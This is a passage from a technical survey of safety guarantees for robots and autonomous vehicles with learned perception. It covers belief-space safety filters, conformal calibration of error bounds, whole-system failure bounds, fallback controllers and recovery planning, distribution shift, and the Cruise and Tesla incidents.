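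The guarantee also limits risk only at each moment, not over a whole run. In a simulated pursuit that began with an accurate estimate, the filtered vehicle collided in 2.5% of runs, although the allowed risk at any one moment was 1.1%. Errors in the learned value function may have contributed, since it classified as safe 8.5% of the states that an accurate grid computation found to be unsafe.

The gain over simpler filters is clearest where uncertainty depends on the route. In one test, a simulated car started near a beacon and drove away from it, past an obstacle, measuring its position from the beacon with noise that grew with distance. With an ordinary filter that treated the estimate as exact, the car collided in 61.3% of 2,000 runs. The new filter prevented all collisions and intervened in 29% of time steps. A filter with a fixed margin large enough for the worst uncertainty did too,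 but intervened in 49%. A smaller fixed margin, set for the typical uncertainty at the obstacle, needed less correction than either, and the car collided in only three runs. An engineer who knows roughly how uncertain the robot will be may therefore do almost as well with a fixed margin.

A cautious filter can treat most of the space as unsafe. In the pursuit, its unsafe area averaged 14 to 37 times that of a filter with perfect knowledge, depending on the initial uncertainty, and the cautious filter intervened in 91% to 100% of runs. Paudel and Borquez chose very noisy sensors to make the effect visible.

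### Moving to gather information

Sometimes the robot is too uncertain to do anything useful until it moves somewhere it can gather more information. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) use a separate controller for this. The robot's belief is a large set of particles, each a guess about the true state. Uncertainty is measured as the radius of a ball, centered on the average guess, that contains a chosen share of the particles, such as 95%. The controller is designed to shrink that radius below a target.

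The controller uses a Lyapunov function W, which is positive while the belief is too spread out. Some available action can always reduce W on average. At each measurement, the controller looks among the actions that reduce W enough for the one closest to the action that leads straight to the goal, so the robot detours only as much as it needs to.

Vahs and colleagues obtain W by reinforcement learning. Suppose that every step spent too uncertain costs at least 1 and that future costs are discounted by a factor gamma per step. If W is the lowest expected total cost, then under the best action

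expected next W ≤ (W − 1)/gamma

which is less than W as long as W is below 1/(1 − gamma). With gamma = 0.99, the function works wherever the expected cost is under 100. This proof needs the exact optimal cost, whereas training gives only an approximation.

A safety filter then corrects the chosen action. It ranks the particles by how close each has come to failure since the last measurement, drops the worst few, and keeps all the others safe. If the filter can always find such an action, the true state stays safe until the next measurement with a probability of at least 1 − delta, where delta sets the share of particles dropped. Over M measurements the guarantee weakens to (1 − delta)^M. To reach 95% for a run with 90 measurements, delta must be about 0.06%, which takes at least 1,755 particles. (The formula printed in the paper would give 3.3%, which guarantees only 5% over the run.)

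The filter applies the split conformal formula to the particles, so it needs no calibration runs with known true states. However, it assumes that the particles are independent draws from the correct belief. If the sensor model is wrong, all the particles may gather in the wrong place, and a small radius then gives false confidence. The guarantee for several measurements also assumes that a new measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe. This assumption can fail if the few dropped particles are the ones close to the true state, though Vahs and colleagues report that they never observed such a failure.

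Gathering information can also conflict with staying safe. In one of their test problems, the most accurate measurements are available at the edge of the failure set. In another, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls. The filter may then block every informative action, and the robot gets stuck. When W stops falling, they have the robot try a different informative action. This helped in their tests but has no guarantee. They report better safety and more completed tasks than with planners that search for goals, safety and information all at once, both on these problems and on a floating robot that locates itself by its impacts with walls.

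### Unfamiliar states as failures

All these methods need a model of the sensor or a bound on its error. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) instead uses a world model, a network that predicts how the scene in the camera images will change when the robot acts. A safety filter can run its reachability analysis inside such a model. But the model may confidently predict a safe outcome in a situation its training data did not cover.

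Seo and colleagues' filter therefore also tracks the model's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. When this uncertainty exceeds a threshold calibrated by conformal prediction, the filter counts the prediction as a failure, like a collision. Reachability analysis then finds the states from which the robot could no longer avoid either kind of failure, so the filter can intervene before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation. They tested this in simulation and on a real robot arm controlled from camera images.

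A threshold calibrated on familiar cases limits how often the filter rejects them by mistake, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones. For example, a filter that relied on ensemble disagreement would not have stopped Khan and Šiljak's block-pushing robot on the slippery floor.

### What each method gives up

Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle's route leads through a dim tunnel, where its position error can reach 60 cm instead of the usual 20 cm. Without training images from the tunnel, Chou and colleagues' planner rejects every route through it. With them, the planner can find a route, but its global error bound would make the vehicle allow for 60 cm on the open road too. The optimizer in VISION-SLS would route the vehicle through the tunnel if the lane is wide enough for the larger tube, and would choose a detour if one has a lower objective value. Both methods need images from the tunnel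 with known positions.

Paudel and Borquez's filter would let the vehicle in and steer it away from the walls as its uncertainty grew. Vahs and colleagues' controller would first send the vehicle somewhere it could improve its position estimate, such as a surveyed marker near the entrance. Neither method uses labelled images from the tunnel directly, but both require a noise model for the position measurements there, and building one for a learned estimator usually takes such images. Seo and colleagues' filter needs no such noise model. It would let the vehicle in if the tunnel resembled the world model's training data and keep it out otherwise, regardless of how wide the lane was or how poor the position estimate.

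A wrong bound or noise model can let the vehicle drift out of the trusted region unnoticed. If the position error in the tunnel is really a metre, the vehicle may be scraping the wall while its estimated position is still well inside the lane.

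## Bounding the risk from the excluded region

An engineer can make the guarantee for a trusted region as strong as they like by excluding more cases. Suppose a safety filter fails in half of the encounters with blurred images, which make up 4% of all encounters, and never fails in the rest. If the vehicle hands every blurred encounter to a human, the filter's failure rate drops from 2% to zero. But if the human also crashes in half of those encounters, the road is no safer than before. The guarantee therefore means little without a bound on how often the system excludes cases and how often those cases end in failure.

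### One bound for the whole system

A run of fixed length either starts outside the trusted region, starts inside and leaves, or stays inside to the end. The probability of failure is the sum over these three possibilities:

P(failure) = p_out · f_out + p_leave · f_leave + p_stay · f_stay

Each p is the share of runs of that kind, and each f is their failure rate. Because p_stay is at most 1,

P(failure) ≤ p_out · f_out + p_leave · f_leave + f_stay

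For runs that start outside, f_out is the failure rate of the fallback. For runs that leave, f_leave depends on whether the robot detects that it has left. If it does, the fallback takes over mid-run. Otherwise, the ordinary controller continues where nobody has verified it. If an engineer knows nothing about one of these failure rates, the only safe value for it is 1.

Suppose an engineer simulates 10,000 complete runs that were not used to build the system, and wants 99% confidence in the total. Five quantities need a binomial bound, so each can have a beta of 0.2%. All five bounds then hold together with 99% confidence, by the union bound.

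| Runs | Number | Failures | Bound on share of runs | Bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start outside | 400 | 8 | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Leave during the run | 300 | 15 | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| Stay inside | 9,300 | 20 | not needed | 0.39% |

The total is just under 1%. Dividing beta by five raises the bound for a sample with no failures by only about 35%. Most of the looseness comes from assuming all five quantities are at their upper limits at once. By comparison, a single binomial bound on the 43 failures in 10,000 runs gives 0.61%.

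The single bound is better whenever one simulator can run the whole system. Separate terms are useful when the fallback is a human driver, whose behavior the simulator may not reproduce. They also let an engineer run extra fallback trials, as long as these start from rejected cases in the proportions that occur in operation. If winter doubles the share of rejected starts, the engineer can update p_out without repeating the other tests, provided the failure rates have not changed.

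### The road crossing as an example

Hu's road-crossing study supplies most of the figures for a real comparison. The classifier rejected 4.67% of starts, the certified failure rate in the trusted region was 0.79%, and the certificate without the restriction was 2.66%. Hu did not publish a total for the restricted method, so the totals here are a new calculation from those figures. The certificate already counts failures in runs that leave the trusted region, so p_leave needs no separate term. If the fallback fails in a share f of rejected cases, the total is at most

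4.67% · f + 95.33% · 0.79% = 4.67% · f + 0.75%

If the fallback failed in every rejected case, the restricted method's bound on the failure rate would be about 5.4%, twice the unrestricted method's 2.66%. The restricted method has the lower bound only if the fallback fails in fewer than about 41% of rejected cases.

The 4.67% rejection rate used to compute that threshold is an estimate, but it comes from 200,000 test starts, so the uncertainty matters little. An upper bound on the rate with beta = 0.00001 is about 4.9%, which lowers the threshold to 39%.

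The calculation also assumes, more doubtfully, that the rejection rate and the certified rates refer to the same distribution of starts. The classifier probably rejects a smaller share of starts in the learned safe set, where the certification runs began. If it rejects only 2.4% there, the share of unrestricted runs in which inference failed, the worst possible total is 3.2% and the threshold rises to 79%. Starts outside the learned safe set also need a fallback, and neither method's total includes them.

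The classifier rejects 4.67% of starts. The observed failure rates, 2.19% over all starts and 0.54% over accepted starts, imply that the belief-space filter would fail in about 36% of rejected cases. A vehicle that raised a flag and then kept using the same filter would be as dangerous as one without the classifier. The classifier reduces risk only if the fallback fails in fewer than about 36% of these difficult cases.

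### Regions that runs seldom or never enter

If none of n independent runs enters a region, the failure-free binomial bound applies with visits in place of failures. With confidence 1 − beta, the region's visit probability p satisfies

p ≤ 1 − beta^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/beta)/n

For 2,000 runs and beta = 0.01, the upper bound on the probability that a run visits the excluded region is 0.23%. Even if every visit ended in failure, the region would add at most 0.23 percentage points to the total risk, so the estimator needs no error bound there.

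The engineer has to choose the region before looking at these runs. This rules out simply lumping together whichever boxes turn out to be empty, such as the 11 of 20 boxes that the runs never entered in Geng and colleagues' racing-car experiment. Exchangeability gives a weaker bound that allows for this. Take the n calibration runs together with the new one, and count the runs that enter some box no other run enters. Each of the M boxes can contribute at most one such run. The new run is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the probability that it enters a box missed by all the calibration runs is at most

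M/(n + 1)

With 20 boxes and 1,000 runs, this is 2%, averaged over calibration sets. If the engineer then keeps the list of empty boxes unchanged and none of 2,000 new runs enters any of them, the 0.23% bound applies.

The same reasoning works for a region that only a few runs enter. Suppose 2 of 2,000 runs enter a box at the edge of the lane. Then, with 99% confidence, the probability that a run enters the box is at most 0.42%. The engineer can skip the error bound for the box and cut the box out of every reachable set. A run that never enters the box and stays within the error bounds elsewhere also stays inside the trimmed sets. The probability of leaving them is therefore at most alpha + 0.42%.

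Calibrating an error bound for that box would take far more data. At one visit per thousand runs, collecting the 139 visits needed in the earlier seven-box example would take about 139,000 runs. The visit probability can be added to the failure bound instead, but it is valid only for one controller and one distribution of starts. The count would no longer apply if a new controller steered towards the edge of the lane.

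### Refusal and handover to a human

A robot that has not started moving can refuse the task. A delivery drone that stays on its pad, for example, misses a delivery but avoids the risks of flight. A robot that is already moving still has to act after it refuses. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the usual aim as a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop on the road shoulder. It also warns that the logic for handing control from one system to another can fail, and that researchers working on safety algorithms tend to neglect this possibility.

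Handing over to a human works only if the human has time to react. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the scene and steer travels 42 metres in that time. A test of the classifier would count an alarm two seconds before a crash as a correct rejection, even though the alarm would come too late for this driver to prevent the crash.

Late warnings are a concern in the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists nine crashes in conditions such as glare, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect impaired visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that an updated detection system might have affected three of the nine. In July 2026, the agency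 was still asking Tesla for information about whether drivers get enough time to respond (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

These crashes do not give a value for f_out, because nobody has counted how often visibility deteriorated and the driver took over successfully. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

### A more cautious filter

For rejected starts, Hu suggests a more cautious filter that ignores the belief. In the trials described earlier, such a filter failed in 22.3% of encounters with people who stayed within the inferred bound and in 8.1% of encounters with people who could leave it. If rejected cases failed at the first rate, the total risk in the road-crossing example would be about 1.8%, and at the second rate it would be about 1.1%. Both are well below the unrestricted 2.66%.

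But the classifier did not select the starts in those trials, and rejected starts may be more dangerous for any filter. The cautious filter was also a neural network without a certificate, whereas Hu's procedure requires a fallback certified safe at the rejected start. It was also so slow that the vehicle would spend many rejected encounters stopped in the road.

### A recovery plan that is always ready

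A fallback may be safe in some places and dangerous in others. For example, a drone that loses its vision can land in a field but not on a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by restricting what the robot does before anything goes wrong. The method uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again.

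The engineer first chooses a recovery set, a set of safe states where the robot can remain without using its learned perception. For the drone, this might be all landed states away from the road. At each step the controller computes two plans that begin with the same action. One pursues the task using the learned estimate. The other reaches the recovery set using only measurements that remain accurate when the learned perception fails, such as speed and orientation. This recovery plan must work for every disturbance and estimation error within chosen limits. If an alarm sounds at the next step, the robot follows the recovery plan computed at the previous step.

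In a simulated road crossing, the drone slowed down and kept the option of landing on the near side. It crossed only when it had found a plan that could reach the far side without vision. A comparison controller that looked for a landing place only after vision failed had to land on the road.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if the alarm sounds no later than the first moment when the estimation error exceeds its limit. They therefore need to calibrate only one anomaly score per run, the score at that moment. As with other whole-run scores, these are exchangeable if the runs are. Suppose 99 calibration runs contain such a fault and the engineer chooses a 5% miss rate. The alarm then sounds whenever the current score is above the fifth-smallest of the 99. The probability that it misses a new fault is at most

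chosen miss rate + 1/(m + 1) + shift

where m is the number of calibration runs with a fault. The shift is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the distribution of cases at the first fault differs between calibration and operation. It is zero if the environment stays the same and the calibration runs use the same controller, with a supervisor that knows the true error and triggers the fallback at the first fault. In this example the bound is then 6%. Since only a missed fault can cause a failure, the whole-system risk is at most the probability of a fault times this miss rate. If 20% of runs have a fault, that is 1.2%.

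Only runs with a fault count towards m, and bounding the miss rate at 5% takes at least 20 of them. If one run in twenty has a fault, the engineer needs about 400 runs in total. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) avoid the need for runs with faults by calibrating their alarms on normal runs. Like Seo and colleagues' threshold, this calibration limits only false alarms.

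Sinha and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position and heading, and the weather could deteriorate during a run. If the alarm sounded, the fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The miss rate stayed below its bound at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms at a 5% risk tolerance. At a 10% tolerance, the aircraft never left the runway, whereas without the fallback it would have left in over 80% of the runs in which the alarm sounded.

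The proof assumes that the remaining sensors are exact and that the recovery set is safe. A stopped aircraft cannot run off the runway, but another aircraft that is about to land could still hit it. The method also has no way to return to normal operation after a false alarm.

### Choosing a recovery while moving

Later work lets the robot choose between several recoveries, but choosing takes time. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses a fast detector to flag anything unusual and a language model to assess whether it is dangerous and select a response. The detector ran 20 times a second on an onboard computer, 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over the internet. This implies that each query took about 18 seconds, during which a drone flying at 5 metres per second would cover about 90 metres.

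Their controller therefore keeps the ordinary plan and several recovery plans possible until the answer arrives. This works only if the answer comes within an assumed maximum delay. They suggest a simple field test can be enough to bound typical network delays, but a lost connection could cause a longer delay than any bound found that way.

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, have the drone look for recovery places itself. During normal flight, a vision-language model searches the camera image for suitable places, such as empty flat roofs, and the drone stores their positions. Each search took 5.8 seconds on average. After an alarm, planning a path to a stored position took 1.3 seconds, so the drone still needs enough room to fly safely for that long.

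The planner also avoids hazards that it detects from text descriptions of the scene, such as a person on a ladder. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version detected 82% of unsafe descriptions, while two versions with other text models detected 59% and 51%. Ganai and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on safe descriptions, which again limits only false alarms.

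### When the fallback shares the fault

A fallback can make things worse if it acts on the estimate that has just failed. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. Koopman (2024) reports in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the robotaxi hit her, braked and stopped with her underneath. Its software had lost track of her and classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull out of the traffic lane. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the robotaxi began to move again and dragged her 20 feet.

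The vehicle pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. It had requested guidance from remote staff but did not wait for it. Koopman argues that waiting for confirmation before moving would have avoided the dragging. Staying put would also not have required a correct estimate of the pedestrian's position.

Multiplying failure rates is also invalid when the failures share causes. Suppose a lane estimator fails in 5% of runs and a camera-based pull-over system fails in 2%. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.1% of runs. If glare causes most failures of both systems, both could fail in nearly 2% of runs. In the whole-system bound, f_out must therefore be the fallback's failure rate among rejected cases, not its average over all cases.

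Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the fallback different inputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which pairs a capable driving system with a simpler safety layer, keeps the outputs of upstream learned components out of the safety layer. *PROOF* (2026) trains a legged robot to walk without vision when its depth camera seems unreliable. The robot uses a learned uncertainty estimate from its own vision network to decide when to switch, so it would not use the fallback if the network's output were wrong but the estimated uncertainty were low.

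A fallback controller can still use the estimate if the estimate is good enough where the fallback operates. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that such a controller can keep a robot inside a small safe set using imperfect estimates, provided the estimation error has a known bound in that set. This suits an estimator that is reliable near the centre of the lane and poor at the edge, but it does not help when glare blinds the camera everywhere.

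Even a timely switch to a fallback with good inputs may not prevent failure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 simulated episodes that ended unsuccessfully despite its monitor, 24 of them safety failures. The fallback activated in all 30, but mostly could not recover in dense traffic or on tightly constrained routes.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for measuring such failures in driverless vehicles. An engineer would report how often the fallback succeeds when it is needed, with a lower confidence bound equal to one minus the upper bound on f_out. The report would also state the kind of fault, the road conditions, the manoeuvre and the time available. The paper distinguishes what a fallback should achieve by design from what tests show it can achieve in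 a particular scene. A manoeuvre that stops the vehicle safely on the shoulder in 99% of tests may almost always fail where parked cars block the shoulder.

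## When deployment no longer matches calibration

Every statistical guarantee described so far applies only to cases that arise in the same way as the calibration cases. In operation, that match can fail because the surroundings are new, the calibration runs came from a simulator, someone has changed the controller, or people react to the robot.

### What each mismatch does to a guarantee

New surroundings change how often each kind of case occurs and may add kinds absent from calibration. As with Sinha and colleagues' alarm, the miss rate can rise by at most d, the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. Lindemann and colleagues describe robust conformal prediction, which uses a known limit on such a shift to enlarge the bound in advance. To keep misses to at most 5% when d may be as large as 0.04, an engineer can calibrate at alpha = 0.01, which takes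 at least 99 runs instead of the 19 needed at alpha = 0.05. If d may be 0.05 or more, no finite bound is large enough in the worst case. A limit on d is also hard to justify for camera images from places the vehicle has never been.

Suppose simulated runs certify a failure rate of one in a million. If 0.1% of real runs have a wet lens, which the simulator never produces, and half of those runs fail, the real failure rate is at least 0.05%, or 500 times the certified rate.

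A new controller changes which states the robot visits. This invalidates bounds calibrated on whole runs, but not bounds that hold at each individual state.

People's movements may depend on what the robot does. For example, pedestrians may step out in front of a slow car but wait for a fast one to pass, so runs with a slow car are not exchangeable with runs in which the car accelerates.

### How using a bound can make it wrong

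Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle passes parked lorries, and calibration without a safety margin gives an error bound of 20 cm. The engineer therefore makes the vehicle keep 20 cm further from the lorries. This moves it towards the edge of the lane, where the network had fewer training images and the error bound must be 30 cm. If the engineer increases the margin to 30 cm, the vehicle moves further out and needs a bound of 35 cm.

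In this example, each extra centimetre of margin adds half a centimetre to the required bound. Repeated calibration then approaches a fixed point at 40 cm, where the margin equals the bound that the vehicle needs when it drives with that margin. If each extra centimetre added more than a centimetre to the required bound, the margin would keep growing until the vehicle ran out of lane.

The same circularity arises when the bound applies to predictions of other people's movements. A larger margin changes the vehicle's path, people respond to the new path, and their response changes the prediction errors that the margin has to cover.

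### When an opponent steers the robot

How often a vehicle enters a region depends partly on the other drivers. The engineer left the box at the edge of the lane without an error bound because the probability of a visit was at most 0.42%. Suppose other drivers later learn that the vehicle moves aside and slows down when they drift towards it, which lets them cut in. If they force the vehicle into the box in 30% of encounters, and the estimator fails in half of those, the estimator fails in 15% of all encounters. The estimator is no worse than before, and the 0.42% bound was correct for the drivers in the calibration runs.

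A change of season might double the vehicle's visits to the region where it performs worst. An opponent who profits from the vehicle's errors has a reason to find that region and steer it there as often as possible. The opponent may be a driver who only wants to cut in or, as in Hu and colleagues' road crossing, a deceptive person who gains by keeping the vehicle's belief undecided. If nothing limits what the opponent can do, the engineer can only safely assume a visit probability of 1. The total risk then depends on the failure rate inside the region, which the engineer never measured.

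Testing against a trained opponent, as Hu did, helps but covers only that opponent, and someone may find a better strategy after deployment. For stronger protection, an engineer can use reachable sets to show that no permitted action by another driver can push the vehicle into the region where the estimator is unreliable. Alternatively, the engineer can prove an error bound that holds wherever the vehicle goes.

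### One score for a whole room

*Perceive with Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) calibrates such a bound for a four-legged robot that walks through rooms full of unfamiliar chairs. A pretrained network draws boxes around the obstacles it detects from the robot's depth camera. Each calibration room's nonconformity score is the smallest expansion that makes these boxes contain all the visible obstacles at every one of 400 sampled robot states.

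The planner uses the same 400 states, so changing the route cannot increase the score. Only the rooms have to be exchangeable. This protection takes a lot of data, because 400 rooms with 400 states each require 160,000 views with known obstacles but provide only 400 scores.

With an allowed miss rate of 15%, the boxes had to expand by 75 cm on each side. A version that averaged errors over the states expanded them by 5 cm. In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot using the 75 cm expansion had no collisions, while the averaging version exceeded its allowed miss rate at every setting tested.

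Expanding the box around every chair by 75 cm could block the way to the goal. To limit this, the robot treats a place as occupied only if every view so far has marked it as occupied. This rule is safe whenever the expanded boxes are correct from all 400 states, which the calibration guarantees for at least 85% of rooms.

Mei and colleagues then used the simulator's calibration on a real robot. At about 0.4 metres per second, the robot collided in 3 of 30 rooms, while the averaging version collided in half of them. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot collided in 3 of 15 rooms and the averaging version in 10. The 20% collision rate at the higher speed is above the 15% limit, but with only 15 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. These tests can't show whether the limit holds on the real robot. The proof covers real rooms only if they and their depth images come from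 the same distribution as the simulated ones. Mei and colleagues chose depth images because these usually differ little between simulation and reality.

The guarantee holds even if an opponent steers this robot to a bad viewpoint, provided that the viewpoint is among the sampled states. But the proof assumes that the robot knows its own position and that all obstacles stay still, so it does not cover a room with a person moving around in it.

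### Changing the controller in small steps

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider people who react. A car predicts a pedestrian's path and plans a route that stays a minimum distance plus a radius r away from it. The radius is meant to cover the pedestrian's largest deviation from the prediction during a run. The car starts with a radius large enough to be safe, then repeats three steps:

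1. Drive the current plan many times and compute a conformal bound q on the deviations.
2. Choose a new radius that covers q plus the largest effect that the change of plan could have on the pedestrian's path.
3. Compute the new plan with that radius.

The new radius must satisfy

r_new ≥ q + b · (largest change in any command)

where b limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's commands. The change in the commands depends on the new radius, so r_new appears on both sides. A numerical search can find the smallest radius that works. There is also a formula if changing the radius by one metre shifts the pedestrian's path by at most kappa metres, with kappa below 1. When q is no larger than the current radius r,

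r_new = (q + kappa · r) / (1 + kappa)

If r is 2 metres, q is 1 metre and kappa is 0.5, the new radius is 1.33 metres. The radius has shrunk by 0.67 metres, so the pedestrian's path can shift by at most 0.33 metres, which is the allowance added to q.

This method builds on adversarially robust conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage when an adversary may alter each new case by a limited amount. Here, the alteration comes from the change of plan. With probability at least 1 − delta over the calibration runs, each new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − alpha, even if the radius has not yet converged.

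The confidence applies to each update separately. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set delta to 5%, so over 19 updates the union bound allows up to a 95% chance that at least one guarantee is wrong. Setting delta to 0.26% would reduce that limit to 5%. With 1,000 runs per update, this would only move q from the 93.9% to the 95.4% quantile of the scores.

In a simulated test of the method, a pedestrian moved away from the car, a reaction that the prediction ignores. The method's radius settled at about 78 cm, and coverage stayed at its 90% target. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 54 cm, and coverage fell almost to zero. Recalibrating every time without the extra allowance also gave almost no coverage at first, but coverage recovered once the radius stabilized. These misses are less dangerous than the low coverage suggests, because this pedestrian leaves the predicted path by moving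 away from the car.

In a second test, a drone flew among five others. The first calibration gave a bound of 1.31 metres, and the formula reduced the radius from 8 metres to 3.82. The radius later settled at about 1 metre. There were no collisions, but the uncorrected methods had none either, because the other drones had learned to avoid them. The method used the largest of five separately calibrated radii, which gives 90% coverage for each drone, but the union bound guarantees only 50% for all five together. Scoring each run by the largest deviation of any drone would restore 90% coverage for all five.

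The guarantee depends on b, which can be very large. In the pedestrian model, a small difference in the pedestrian's position can grow by up to 7.6% per step when the car is 80 cm away, the smallest distance allowed. Over 50 steps, this compounds to a factor of about 39. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest that engineers can estimate b from data instead, but then the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is.

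Real people may not respond smoothly enough for any finite b to exist. If a pedestrian crosses whenever the gap in traffic is longer than three seconds, a tiny change in the car's speed can decide whether they cross. The proof also assumes that people keep responding the same way. An opponent who learns from each encounter may respond differently after the next update, even if the plan has hardly changed.

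### Recalibrating until the bound settles

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) avoid estimating b. They run the robot with its current error bounds, calibrate on the new runs, move the bounds most of the way to the new values, and repeat. If changing the bounds always changes the next calibrated values by a smaller amount, the bounds converge to a fixed point. The guarantee holds there because the calibration runs and the deployed runs use the same controller.

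The guarantee does not cover the early rounds. The first round uses no margin for prediction errors, and in the two-agent test this led to collisions in 43% of runs. The early rounds should therefore be run in a simulator.

The table compares this method with a single calibration that used the same total number of calibration runs. Only one agent allowed for prediction errors in the two-agent test, while all three did in the three-agent test. Each entry gives the share of predictions that missed, the share of runs with a collision, and the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal safely within 30 seconds.

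| Method | Two agents (15% misses allowed) | Three agents (10% misses allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Single calibration | 0.3% / 0% / 90.5% | 40.4% / 2.3% / 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% / 0.5% / 96.5% | 11.0% / 1.0% / 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% / 1.5% / 97.0% | 7.1% / 0% / 97.0% |

The single calibration was far too cautious with two agents and far too optimistic with three. Adding a standard safety margin could not have fixed both problems.

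With three agents, repeated calibration without retraining still exceeded the allowed miss rate. The guarantee concerns the share of runs with at least one miss, which is probably higher than the 11% of individual predictions that missed. When Binny and Dixit continued for more rounds, the bounds started changing again, so the process had not reached a stable fixed point. Retraining the predictor in each round worked better, but the proof does not show that the process will settle in a new application.

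### Checking whether a new environment fits the model

Engineers can also test for a mismatch before they rely on a guarantee. Peper and colleagues test their grid of perception-error intervals against data from the new environment with known true states. They use Bayes' rule to turn each cell's error counts into a probability distribution over possible error rates. Their confidence that the cell still fits the new environment is the share of that distribution inside the original intervals.

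Wider intervals fit more environments, but the verifier must then account for worse errors, which lowers the certified safety.

In one test, a simulated agent moved towards a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. Confidence was 0.65 to 0.78 in four data sets from the original environment and zero in ten environments with biased estimates. Even the mildest bias cut the success rate from 100% to about 50%. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller biases because they could not clearly classify the resulting environments as matching or not. The test therefore doesn't show how small a change the method can detect.

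The reported figures are medians over the cells, so a figure of 0.7 is possible even if confidence is zero in almost half of them, and an opponent could steer the robot into those cells. The theorem is for the most conservative method, which would use the lowest confidence of any cell. But the safety guarantee requires all cells to fit at once, and even the lowest confidence can greatly overstate the chance of that. If each of the 576 cells in this test fitted independently with 99% confidence, the chance that all of them fitted would be about 0.3%.

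### Pose estimates without a calibration set

Some methods replace the calibration distribution with assumptions about the camera and the scene. In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) locate a camera from one image of an object with a known shape, such as a stop sign or runway markings. They compute a set that must contain the camera's true pose, meaning its three position coordinates and three angles.

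Before operation, the method divides all possible poses into boxes. For each box, it uses reachability analysis to compute every pixel that the object could light up from any pose in the box. When a real image arrives, the method discards each box that is inconsistent with it. It then uses the positions of the object's corners in the image to rule out more poses in the remaining boxes. The poses that are left form the certified set.

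Ladner and colleagues report small certified sets for both synthetic and noisy real images. If the assumptions hold, the set always contains the true pose, even for images from places where an opponent has steered the vehicle. The boxes must cover every pose that could occur, which can take a lot of computation in advance. Dividing each of the six pose coordinates into ten intervals gives a million boxes.

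The proof requires the following to be true of the real system:

- The object's shape and the camera's focal length are known, at least within stated limits.
- The camera follows the pinhole model, in which light travels in straight lines through a single point.
- The number of wrong pixels stays within a chosen budget.
- Noise never removes pixels along the edges of the object.

Ladner and colleagues justify the last assumption by using an event-based camera, which detects edges reliably. Fog, tyre marks or an attacker's paint could still violate it by hiding part of a runway marking. The method might then discard the box that contains the true pose. An empty result is a useful warning, but if a wrong box remains, the result looks like any other certified set.

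An engineer could use the method to check a learned estimator by rejecting any network estimate outside the certified set, but the method does not certify the estimator itself.

### Verifying a controller against a learned camera model

If a vehicle must use a neural network to interpret ordinary road scenes, an engineer can instead model the images the network will receive. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this for a simulated car that must brake before reaching a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a camera image, and another uses that estimate and the true speed to control the brakes.

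A third network replaces the camera. It generates an image from the car's distance, its speed, and a few physical conditions such as lighting. Each condition can take any value in a stated range. The verifier must show that the car stops in time for all starting states in a cell and all conditions in those ranges, even if the conditions change at every step. The model uses only operations that existing verification tools can bound.

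Akinwande and colleagues divide the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They first simulate many runs from each cell to look for collisions. For each remaining cell, they compute the states the car can reach from it. If that isn't conclusive, they also work backwards from the collision states.

With greyscale images, the analysis proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. The previous best method had left 3,868 cells undecided. Many of the collisions were unavoidable, because the car could not stop in time from almost a third of all starting states, even with full braking. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours on graphics processors.

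That complete result uses an older image generator, which reproduces the camera's images less accurately than the new model. With colour images from the new model, Akinwande and colleagues have proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. The other 1,825 are undecided, nearly all because the analysis has not reached them yet.

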